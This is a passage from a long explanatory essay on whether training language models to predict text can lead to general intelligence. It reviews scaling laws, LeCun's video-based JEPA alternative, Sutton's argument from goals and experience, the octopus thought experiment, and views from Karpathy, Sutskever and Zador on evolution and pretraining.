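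The theorem makes the link between prediction and compression exact, but it is not about intelligence, which is only the paper's motivation. It applies to any distribution, including weather records or lists of prices. It assumes a good predictor, so it does not show that training will find one. It also covers the predictor's performance only on the kind of text it was built for, whereas general intelligence includes dealing with unfamiliar situations.

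### How loss falls with scale

Whether training can find good predictors is an empirical matter, and the first large body of evidence came from scaling laws. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues, then working at OpenAI, found that loss fell smoothly as they increased the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that became the standard reference:

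L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the entropy of the text, in nats per token. The other two terms are the extra loss from limited model size and limited data.

The team then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of this size, the formula gives

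1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

If both the model and the data were ten times larger, it would give

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81

Computing power grows roughly with N times D, so the second model would need about a hundred times as much. The typical probability it gave to the correct token (the geometric mean) would rise only from about 14% to 16%, but this would halve the loss that training can still remove, from 0.25 to 0.12.

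How much further the loss can fall depends on the formula's constant, which nobody can measure directly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed data from one of the original paper's graphs and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. Their fit has a constant of 1.82 and gives losses of 1.97 and 1.89 for the same two models. The correction moved the estimated floor by about as much as the loss falls, under the original formula, when computing power increases a hundredfold. Claims that models are close to the limit of prediction, or far from it, are therefore uncertain.

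Small differences in loss can accompany large differences in ability. Chinchilla used about as much computing power as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters but much less data. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, about 0.06 higher than Chinchilla's. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, beating Gopher by more than 7 percentage points. Mazor and colleagues cite later work that found a strong correlation between how well language models compress text and how well they do on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. This is the best direct support for the claim that better prediction leads to greater ability, although the correlation may not hold for models much better than existing ones.

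The Chinchilla formula is now mostly of historical interest, because it describes one type of model trained on one collection of text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since losses on different texts are not comparable. Better data had the same effect as 12 times more computing power, while better models and training methods had the same effect as 3.7 times more. Their largest training runs used less than a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's computing power, so the proportions could differ for leading models. But the result suggests that it matters a lot which text a model learns to predict.

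### Why text may be unusually good data

The case for scaling has to explain why learning to predict text would make a model generally intelligent, when nobody expects that from learning to predict daily temperatures. Lupyan et al. point to vocabulary. Hardly anyone could invent words for exact numbers, but children who hear them learn them easily. People who grow up without number words have trouble keeping track of exact quantities, even if everyone around them uses numbers. A language contains thousands of such ready-made abstractions, which many generations have tried out and improved.

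On this account, words are already a compressed description of the world as people deal with it. A camera records every leaf on a tree in the same detail as the car coming down the road, but someone describing the scene will probably mention the car. A model trained on descriptions gets what people found worth mentioning, along with the categories they use to think about it.

Sutskever adds that quantity can make up for some of what text leaves out. People hear perhaps a billion words in a lifetime, so they need their eyes to learn about the world, whereas a model is trained on trillions of words. He notes that networks trained only on text learned that red is more similar to orange than to blue, and suggests that even visual information "slowly leaks in through text". He still expects models to learn additional things from images.

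Evidence from the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues seems to count against the idea that predicting text is enough. As Lupyan et al. describe it, a particular brain network is active when people hear or read sentences, but not when they work with numbers, understand actions or think about other people's beliefs. Fedorenko and her colleagues conclude that language is a means of communication and that thought does not depend on it. If so, a system that learns only language might learn how people express their thoughts but not how they think.

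Lupyan et al. reply with cases in which people lack language or cannot use it normally. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have difficulty with spatial reasoning and with understanding what others believe. Some people who lose language after a stroke do worse on nonverbal reasoning puzzles and may have trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. But they have no marked problems understanding other people's beliefs, and Lupyan et al. suggest that language may be needed to develop this ability but not to use it later. In experiments, healthy adults learned new categories more easily when the categories had names, and found it harder to learn rules when something interfered with their use of language.

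They also question whether separate brain networks show that other abilities developed without language. Language may have helped develop abilities that now lie outside the language network, with brain areas becoming specialized as people gained practice with language. Language models also develop specialized circuits, for tasks such as making verbs agree with nouns. A model's circuits for grammar may be separate from those it uses for medical diagnosis, even though it learned both from text.

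This is a good answer to the claim that separate networks must have separate origins. It doesn't remove the difficulty for language models, because all the people in these studies had bodies and senses, and most of them could think in many ways before they learned to talk. The studies show that language improves a mind that already has other sources of knowledge. Lupyan et al. propose a more direct test, which is to train some networks on language and others only on nonlinguistic data, then compare them on nonlinguistic versions of the same tasks. They expect the networks without language to do well at tasks that animals can do, but to struggle with analogies and with reasoning about other people's beliefs.

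### A simple rule on a very large scale

Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, compares next-word prediction to evolution. According to The Decoder, he argued in a public debate with Yann LeCun, Pioneer Works' *Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds*, that rules as simple as maximizing offspring or minimizing prediction error can produce great complexity if they operate on a large enough scale. He was responding to a common doubt that guessing the next word could lead to real thought, however good the data.

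Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* extends this argument by distinguishing the process that shaped a system from how the system thinks. Natural selection shaped the human brain by favouring survival and reproduction, but someone solving an equation is thinking about the equation, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy. Similarly, a model trained to predict tokens may solve a problem through steps that have nothing to do with how often one token follows another. The essay adds that, according to a popular theory in neuroscience, brains also learn by constantly predicting sensory input and correcting their errors.

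The comparison with evolution is a good answer to the objection that a system trained to predict the next token can never be more than a next-token predictor. It is a much weaker argument that scaling will succeed. Evolution selected for reproduction in millions of species over billions of years, and only one of them learned to do mathematics. Bacteria have reproduced successfully for most of that time without a nervous system. Whether a simple rule leads to intelligence depends on whether the environment rewards intelligence. Species evolved among predators and rivals that were evolving too, whereas a collection of text does not change in response to the model that learns from it.

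Brown adds that language models have solved Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that researchers have found internal pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed. These results count against the idea that models only repeat what they have read, though models that solve such problems have usually had reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Brown also saw no sign that improvement was levelling off.

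### From lower loss to general ability

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens require little thought. Suppose that one token in 10,000 needs hard reasoning, such as the name of the murderer or the answer to a difficult calculation. A model that cannot do the reasoning gives the correct token a probability of 0.1, and one that can gives it 0.9. The loss on this token falls from 2.30 to 0.11 nats, an enormous improvement. Averaged over all 10,000 tokens, it comes to

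(2.30 − 0.11) / 10,000 ≈ 0.0002

Better reasoning could lower a model's loss by as little as 0.0002. By the Chinchilla formula, making the model and its data ten times larger lowers the loss by more than 500 times that amount. A model could also lower its loss by 0.0002 without any reasoning, by raising the probability it assigns to each correct token from 25% to 25.0055%. Two models with nearly identical losses could therefore differ greatly in their ability to reason.

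Supporters of scaling can reasonably reply that if one token in 10,000 takes reasoning to predict, a training set of 10 trillion tokens contains a billion of them, which is a lot of practice. Predicting them correctly would also save about 400 megabytes when compressing the whole training set, so a general method of reasoning would be worth learning if it took up less space than that. Gradient descent also gives more weight to mistakes. The push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so a token given a probability of 0.1 gets 90 times the push of one given 0.99.

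However, tokens that nobody could predict produce corrections as large as those from tokens the model could learn to predict. A model may give a character's surname a low probability because it failed to use earlier details of the plot, or because the author has just invented the name. Training has to find the useful corrections among many that don't improve the model, and we can't determine how much data this takes from either the compression argument or the scaling laws.

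*larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay from when GPT-3 was the main example, describes the worst case. Its author accepts that larger models will keep lowering the loss, but asks how much larger they would have to be to become meaningfully more intelligent. Most of the abilities people associate with AGI might lie in the last bit of loss above the entropy of text, which would be too small to measure reliably. Enthusiasts' main evidence was that GPT-3 was clearly smarter than GPT-2.

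Models have since become far more capable at written work, including mathematics, without coming anywhere near predicting text perfectly, which counts against the most pessimistic version of this argument. But part of that progress had little to do with loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining losses despite being almost three years apart.

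Even a long list of new abilities might not amount to general intelligence. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) distinguishes capabilities that appear with scale from intelligence, which it describes as using such capabilities to solve problems ever faster and with fewer resources. This resembles Chollet's definition, and next-token prediction rewards intelligence in this sense only indirectly. Sutskever acknowledged the gap in 2023, when he told a Stanford audience that a person could learn calculus from two textbooks and perhaps 200 exercises, whereas a network needed a great many books. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the existing approach would go "really, really far" but was probably not quite the form AGI would take.

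The rare-token example also helps explain why developers add reinforcement learning. Pretraining gives the tokens in the decisive step of a proof the same weight as any others. When a program checks the finished proof, the model can lose the whole reward because of one wrong step, so training concentrates on the tokens that hardly affect the average loss. This works only if the model already succeeds occasionally, because a model that never finds a correct proof gets no rewards to learn from. Under the broad thesis, pretraining has to make the right answer likely enough to turn up, which is much easier than making it the most likely answer every time.

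## The case that text is the wrong starting point

If pretraining has to make the right answers likely enough for the model to produce them, most of what a general intelligence needs must come from the pretraining data. Critics doubt that text can supply it. LeCun argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. Sutton argues that a system that only predicts text has no goal and never observes the consequences of what it says. Some linguists and cognitive scientists argue that words have meaning only for a system that already knows about things other than words. These critics also disagree about what should replace text, and some of their arguments weaken each other.

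### LeCun's comparison with a four-year-old

LeCun has been making the same calculation in talks and interviews for years. A Chinese news report from late November, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), gives a recent version. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens, and storing a token takes about 3 bytes:

20 to 30 trillion × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes

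By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun estimates that the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

He rounds both totals to about 100 terabytes and concludes that training on text alone will never lead to human-level AI.

Earlier versions of the comparison gave other ratios. In 2024, LeCun estimated that a four-year-old had seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models (The Next Web, 2024). The Decoder's account of his debate with Adam Brown puts the optic nerve at 20 megabytes a second but gives a total of about 100 terabytes, a tenth of what that rate implies. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him using 1 megabyte a second. The two optic nerves have roughly 2 million fibres, so the total depends on whether each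 fibre carries half a byte, one byte or ten bytes a second.

| Assumed rate | Visual data by age four | Compared with 60 to 90 terabytes of text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 58 terabytes | 0.6 to 1 times as much |
| 2 megabytes a second | 115 terabytes | 1.3 to 1.9 times as much |
| 20 megabytes a second | 1,152 terabytes | 13 to 19 times as much |

A factor of 50 requires the highest rate and only about 23 terabytes of text. If the two amounts are about equal, as LeCun now says, it is hard to see why the amount of text should rule out human-level AI.

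Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. At 2 megabytes a second, a child looking around a kitchen for ten minutes receives more than a gigabyte of visual data, and most of it repeats what the first few seconds showed. Text is repetitive too. The larger Qwen3 model needed 0.60 bits for each byte of news, and at that rate 60 to 90 terabytes of text would shrink to 4.5 to 7 terabytes. The child's 115 terabytes would have to shrink by a factor of about 17 to 26 to reach the same size. That is plausible for scenes that barely change, but the true figure is uncertain. Repetition is also useful, because a system can learn to predict a hidden part of a scene only if the visible parts contain information about it.

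People born blind receive none of this visual data and still reach full human intelligence, so sight is not essential. This doesn't show that text is enough, because blind children hear, touch, move around and handle objects from birth, and a text-only model does none of these things.

LeCun's case is stronger as a claim about the kind of information in text. He thinks text captures a narrow, abstract part of human knowledge and gives a model no firm intuitions about physics, causes or space. A child picks up these intuitions within months, but LeCun pointed out in the debate with Brown that no robot can clear the dinner table.

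### Predicting a summary of the scene

LeCun thinks more video would not be enough if models learned from it the way language models learn from text. A language model chooses each token from a finite list, but no comparable list exists for the next frame of a video. Even for a small colour image, 256 pixels square, the number of possible images has more than 470,000 digits. LeCun said in the debate that 20 years of attempts to apply text prediction to pixels had failed.

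The number of possibilities can't be the whole problem, because there are also far too many possible paragraphs to list, and language models get around this by producing one token at a time. Video generators also work without listing every possibility. *Atlas* (2026), from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, presents a model that generates up to a minute of high-resolution video.

Noise is the more serious difficulty. Much of what a camera records is unpredictable and doesn't matter, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. A system that has to predict every pixel gets most of its corrections from such details. Text has much less of this problem because writers usually leave them out.

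LeCun's solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of the missing part of a scene without filling in the pixels. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, describes a model trained this way at Meta on data that included more than a million hours of internet video.

The training program cuts each clip into small blocks, two frames long and 16 pixels square, and removes some of them. A network called the encoder turns each remaining block into a list of numbers called an embedding. A smaller network, the predictor, receives these embeddings along with the positions of the missing blocks, and estimates the embeddings that the missing blocks would have had. A second copy of the encoder processes the complete clip to produce the correct answers. The loss is the distance between the estimates and these answers:

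loss = ‖P(E(x), Δ) − E′(y)‖₁

Here x is the clip with gaps, y is the complete clip, and Δ marks the missing positions. E is the encoder, E′ is its copy, and P is the predictor. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences, so estimating an embedding of (0.3, 0.7) as (0.2, 0.9) gives a loss of 0.3.

If a leaf's position is unpredictable, the encoder can lower the loss by leaving it out of the embedding. But the encoder could also bring the loss to zero by giving every block the same embedding, a failure known as collapse. To make collapse less likely, the training program sets the weights of the copy E′ to a slowly moving average of the encoder's weights instead of adjusting them directly.

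Unlike a language model's loss, JEPA's loss can fall either because the model predicts better or because its summaries contain less information. Researchers therefore have to test the model on other tasks.

### What V-JEPA 2 learned from video

The largest version of V-JEPA 2 has about a billion parameters. To test what its embeddings contained, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a small network to answer questions from its output. The combined system correctly identified what people were doing with objects in 77.3% of test clips. In kitchen videos, it had to predict what the cook would do one second later, and its five best guesses included the right action 39.7% of the time, averaged over kinds of action. The previous best system, which was built on a language model and had 8 billion parameters, scored 27.6%. V-JEPA 2's predictions were less accurate further ahead.

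JEPA also benefits from scale, so LeCun's dispute with the AI companies is about what to scale. A larger model, more video, longer training and higher resolution together raised JEPA's average accuracy on six tests by 4 points, to 88.2%.

To connect the predictions to actions, the team then kept the encoder frozen and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with records of the arm's movements. The predictor learned to predict the embedding of the next image from the current image and a possible movement. The training used no rewards and no labels showing what the arm was supposed to do or whether it had succeeded.

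A person gives the system a picture of the goal, such as a cup in the right place. The system uses the predictor to simulate 800 possible movements and compares the predicted embeddings with the embedding of the goal. It then samples new movements close to the best ones, for ten rounds in total. The arm makes the best movement it found, which can cover at most about 13 centimetres, and the process starts again from a new camera image. Planning one movement takes 16 seconds.

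The team ran the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a robot model that learns by imitating recorded movements, succeeded in 15% of attempts with the cup and 10% with the box, although its training included more than a million recordings of robots at work. The team also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video, but it needed four minutes per movement and never completed the task. These results support LeCun's view that planning takes less computation when a model predicts summaries instead of pixels, though the percentages are rough because the team made only ten attempts per task in each laboratory.

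However, people did much of the planning. For each pick-and-place task, they gave the system three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. They also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. Assran and colleagues note that as plans get longer, prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially.

V-JEPA 2 was also trained on more than 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, yet it can do very little of what a four-year-old can. The comparison is not a fair test of LeCun's whole proposal, because the video had low resolution and the model could not choose where to look or touch anything. But it still suggests that children's advantage does not come from the amount of visual data they receive.

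None of these robot experiments compared a system built on video with one built on text. The team also joined the encoder to a language model, and the combination got the best results of any model with about 8 billion parameters on several tests of answering questions about videos. Evidently, vision learned without words can be added to a model that learned from text, which fits both the broad scaling thesis and LeCun's view.

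Newer results are mixed. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's circle support JEPA's choice of what to predict, but also show that existing models are still brittle. According to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026), LeCun and Randall Balestriero reported in October that a small model with good data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger.

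### Sutton's argument from goals

In his 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and he denied that predicting the next token counts as a goal, because it changes nothing in the world. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what would happen. His objection applies equally to V-JEPA 2's million hours of video, because the learner cannot affect recorded video or text.

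Suppose a training text describes someone leaving ice on a hot stove, and the model predicts "froze" as the next word. The actual word is "melted", so training corrects the model. But the correction comes from what the writer wrote, and the model never observes what happens to the ice. If the writer had been wrong, training would have pushed the model towards the mistake.

Silver and Sutton extended this argument in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They object even to reinforcement learning in which human raters judge a model's answer before anyone has acted on it, because a model trained this way cannot discover a plan that is better than the raters realize. They want rewards based on results, so a health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep instead of a rater's opinion of its advice. They also want agents that learn over months or years, without starting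 afresh in each conversation.

Sutton also worries that human knowledge runs out. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls language models both a positive and a negative example of his "bitter lesson", the claim that methods that make good use of growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Training on the internet let developers use enormous amounts of computing power, but the internet is finite and the world is far bigger. He thinks it is a mistake to use computer-generated training data to get around this limit.

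His former student Khurram Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. To generate useful training data for it, experts would first have to work out what the data should look like, but a drone that learned from its own flights would not need this help. The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies had done well by training their systems mainly in simulation. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had built and corrected those simulations, and asked why the agent should not do this for itself.

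Reinforcement learning after pretraining answers the basic form of Sutton's objection. When a model writes a program and a computer runs it, the model's goal is to pass the tests, and the result doesn't depend on what anyone would have said. The model's output also affects what follows, because a mistake in the third line can break the tenth. Transformer credits this kind of training with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use.

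The disagreement is now about whether this is enough. Transformer points out that animals can learn in open-ended situations where no move is clearly right and it is hard to tell which action led to the result, and that models still struggle with this. Developers decide which tasks have a checker, so the human bottleneck that Javed describes remains. Sutton's most persistent complaint is that a model's weights stop changing when training ends. He does not count the notes an assistant may keep about a user as learning.

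Even so, some of the best evidence for learning from experience involves systems that started with human data. Silver and Sutton point to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model, so it followed the approach described by the broad scaling thesis.

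Sutton told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge can help, and that future robots will probably be copies of experienced robots that go on learning. But he told Patel that a language model is not a proper starting point, because nothing in its training defines what is true. This objection is weaker for a model whose later training uses proof checkers and program execution. If pretraining gives such a model useful guesses and experience corrects the bad ones, it matters less that the guesses came from text.

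### The octopus argument

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine might show intelligence by passing for human in a written conversation. Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026) says that language models have passed this test by many measures, but argues that fluent writing doesn't settle whether they are intelligent.

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument for separating fluency from understanding. They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, which has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the people. It handles small talk well and can even respond politely when the person describes a coconut catapult. Then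 the person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation that pairs expressions with what speakers intend to communicate by them. Because text contains only the expressions, they argue, a learner that sees only text cannot work out the intentions. They argue similarly that a system that had read a great deal of Java code, without ever seeing what the programs did, could not learn to run one.

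The argument contains a prediction about behaviour and a claim about understanding. The prediction has not held up well, since current language models give sensible advice about bears. Their training text includes plenty of such advice, whereas the islanders had presumably never discussed bears, so the octopus seems to have failed because it had read too little.

The claim about understanding is harder to test, because Bender and Koller would not accept good answers as proof. But expressions are less cut off from what they refer to than Bender and Koller's account suggests. Real collections of code include tests that specify what a function should return for a given input, which is evidence about what the code does. Bender and Koller also accept that a system could learn meaning if its data connected language to something outside language. Models trained on captioned images have such data,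 so the argument applies in full only to the strict scaling thesis.

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers questioned whether thinking requires senses at all. He considers "pure thinkers", imaginary beings that can think but have never had any senses. An old example is Avicenna's floating man, who comes into existence suspended in the air, sees and feels nothing, and still knows that he exists. Chalmers argues that a pure thinker is possible in principle and could, for example, do mathematics, though it could not have every kind of thought. Without sight, it would not know what red looks like. If he is right, a language model's lack of senses is not enough to show that it doesn't think.

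Chalmers's reply works best against the claim that all thought requires a body or senses. It doesn't answer much of the octopus argument, because a pure thinker that can do arithmetic may still not know what a coconut is. Chalmers also says he is not arguing that language models think or understand. Even if a being could reason without senses, next-token prediction might never produce one.

### Tenenbaum's alternative, modelled on children

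Tenenbaum's essay in *Daedalus* focuses more on what a learner has before it encounters words than on what words mean. He contrasts "scaling up" intelligence from simple pattern learning with "growing up", as children do. He argues that brains can, from the start, model the world, estimate the results of possible actions and choose between those actions. He denies that these abilities simply emerge from learning to predict patterns, whether in speech or in images. If he is right, LeCun's proposed replacement for language models has the same flaw they do.

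A language model is one component of Tenenbaum's systems. One experiment used descriptions of red and yellow blocks on tables, such as tall red stacks near the middle and short stacks near the edge. People judged whether a bump would knock more red or more yellow blocks to the floor. The language model translated each description into a program that simulated the scene. The team averaged a few simulations from each of a few translations, and these averages predicted people's answers almost as well as an earlier system that worked from pictures.

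A later prototype automatically selects which causes to include in its model. Given the results of several canoe races, it estimates each athlete's strength. If it is then told that one of them barely slept, it adds tiredness to the model and recalculates. Its judgments about such surprises were much closer to people's than those of a language model alone.

Tenenbaum calls this work preliminary and acknowledges that scientists wrote at least part of the code in the domains where such models predict people best. Sutton warns against this in "The Bitter Lesson." In the canoe prototype, the language model also supplies more than grammar, including assumptions learned from text, such as that stronger athletes tend to put in more effort. The experiments are good evidence that explicit simulation helps with some kinds of reasoning, but they don't show that a system must be capable of it before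 learning language.

### What AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have shown

LeCun and Silver have each raised more than $1 billion to test their views. LeCun's AMI Labs wants to build world models that predict the results of actions. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) says the aim is for AI to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. According to Transformer, such models might eventually simulate cause and effect beyond the physical world, for example to help a company plan its entry into a new market.

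The main public evidence for AMI's approach is still V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's team built at Meta. In September 2026, AMI's head of world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). He would not discuss product plans. LeCun has also continued his academic work. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a model that adjusts during planning when, say, an object turns out to be lighter than expected. LeCun and his colleagues are therefore also working on the problem Sutton raised about fixed weights.

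AMI may find good data harder to get than language model developers did. Transformer reports that startups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads, because first-person video of ordinary tasks is much scarcer than text.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, hopes to reach superintelligence without human data by building what it calls "superlearners" (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). The company has no product yet. Investors valued it at $5 billion in April, and by September it had hired four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*).

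Its best evidence also comes from earlier work. Silver's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. But chess has fixed rules, a clear winner and a perfect simulator, so a program can easily play millions of games. Most of what people do has none of these advantages. Three of the new recruits worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at StarCraft II, a much messier video game. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players from recordings of their games, and only then improved through reinforcement learning.

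## The view that text training replaces evolution but not a lifetime of learning

AlphaStar needed recordings of human games because an untrained program that acts at random hardly ever wins at StarCraft, and without wins there is nothing to reward. Young animals start with far more than random behaviour. Several researchers therefore take a position between the two camps: they think training on text can give a machine a head start like the one evolution gave animals, but that the machine still lacks something people use to learn during their lives.

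### A head start from documents

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, set out this position in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), a reply to Sutton. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It would not manage this by twitching its muscles at random and waiting for rewards, as an untrained reinforcement learning system does. Karpathy concludes that DNA somehow encodes a powerful starting state for the brain, and that much of what looks like learning in young animals is maturation. Developers cannot rerun evolution, but they can pretrain a model on documents from the internet, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution."

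He had tried to do without such a head start. One of his early projects at OpenAI, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *AGI is still a decade away*, was an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It stumbled around, and rewards came too rarely for it to learn anything. Developers now train such agents starting from a language model, which works much better. This is good practical evidence that reinforcement learning needs something to start from, at least with the methods so far.

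Sutton's side cites AlphaZero and animals as examples of learning from experience alone. Karpathy accepts neither example, because Go is a simple, closed world and animals inherit abilities that evolved. He calls language models "ghosts" because they imitate what people have written and have no bodies or drives. Further training might make them more like animals, or they might stay as different from animals as planes are from birds.

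The zebra example fits this view poorly, because a zebra is born able to run and text does not teach running. Pretraining gives a model a head start in language, facts and written reasoning, so it replaces evolution only in the loose sense that the model no longer begins from nothing.

Karpathy also thinks that during pretraining a model separately acquires knowledge and develops internal circuits for solving problems. He suspects that the knowledge holds models back, because they rely on it and do badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove most of it and keep a "cognitive core". He would also add things like curiosity, play, and some equivalent of culture, in which models write books for other models.

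Karpathy is less sure about reinforcement learning, which he thinks people use mainly for motor skills such as throwing a ball through a hoop. Mowshowitz disagrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He says he predicts people's behaviour, including his own, better when he assumes they also use reinforcement learning for intellectual tasks. Neither offers more than informal evidence.

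### What evolution may have built into people

Sutskever is more doubtful that pretraining has a counterpart in nature. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, recorded in November 2025, he told Patel that pretraining is meant to fill the role of both childhood and evolution but differs greatly from each. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model has and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make.

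One explanation is that people inherit much of what they need from evolution. Sutskever finds this plausible for vision, hearing and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. He thinks that at five he could already recognize cars well enough to drive, although a five-year-old spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. But our early ancestors did not do mathematics or write computer programs, so if people also learn these skills quickly and reliably, he argues, they must have a better general way of learning.

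The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Mathematics is recent, but it may draw on much older abilities, such as the basic sense of number and space that Chollet attributes to evolution. These abilities could help a person learn algebra even though they didn't evolve for that purpose.

Sutskever illustrates the missing ability with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

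Sutskever also suspects that emotions play an important role. He recalls reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever compares emotions to a value function, which in reinforcement learning estimates partway through a task how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, but a learner without a value function has to wait until the game ends. Sutskever says a system can learn the same things without a value function, just more slowly, so by his own account a value function cannot be all that models lack.

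He is puzzled that evolution could build in a desire for social standing. Genes can connect a smell sensor to the brain's reward system, but there is no sensor for being respected. Marblestone addresses this puzzle in Patel's *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, using a theory by the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes. The theory divides the brain into a learning part, mainly the cortex, and an older "steering" part with inborn reactions and simple senses of its own.

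Suppose the steering part makes a child flinch when something small and dark skitters towards them. Another group of cells learns to predict the flinch a moment ahead from activity in the cortex. As the cortex learns to recognize spiders, and later the word "spider", these cells learn to use both in their predictions. Eventually the sentence "there's a spider on your back" can alarm the child, although the genes contain nothing about sentences. Respect could develop the same way from crude inborn reactions to faces, voices and friendliness.

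Marblestone thinks AI researchers have neglected the brain's steering regions. Next-token prediction uses one simple loss throughout, whereas evolution may have produced many losses that switch on at different ages and direct different brain areas to learn different things. His main evidence is that researchers cataloguing mouse brain cells found many more specialized types in the steering regions than in the cortex. That would make sense if the steering regions need detailed inborn wiring and the cortex mostly repeats one general design. But nobody yet knows how most of these cells connect or what they do, and Marblestone presents the theory as a direction to explore.

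Text may supply some of this too. Marblestone told Transformer that models trained on a huge sample of human writing seem to pick up an approximation of human values, which developers can then adjust. Sutskever thinks a model might get something like a value function from pretraining, but he does not think this is obvious.

### The genome is too small to store a trained brain

Erdil's point that genes cannot specify the brain's connections one by one matters for any comparison between evolution and pretraining. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador worked out the size of the gap in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019). Each of the genome's 3 billion letters is one of four, so it takes 2 bits:

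3 × 10^9 letters × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits

A brain has about 10^11 nerve cells and 10^14 connections. Picking out one cell among 10^11 as the target of a connection takes about 37 bits:

10^14 connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

The wiring diagram is therefore about 600,000 times too big for the genome, even if the genome contained nothing else. A roundworm's wiring diagram, by contrast, would fit in its genome. The worm has 302 nerve cells and about 7,000 connections, which would take roughly 60,000 bits to record, and its genome holds about 200 million bits.

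Like Erdil, Zador concluded that human genes specify only general rules, such as which cell types connect to which. This fits Karpathy's zebra example, because compact rules can produce a brain that is ready to run. Zador thinks inborn structure explains much of what animals can do, but he does not claim AI succeeded by copying it. He told Middlebrooks (2024) that transformers, the networks behind language models, bear very little resemblance to anything he expects to find in the brain.

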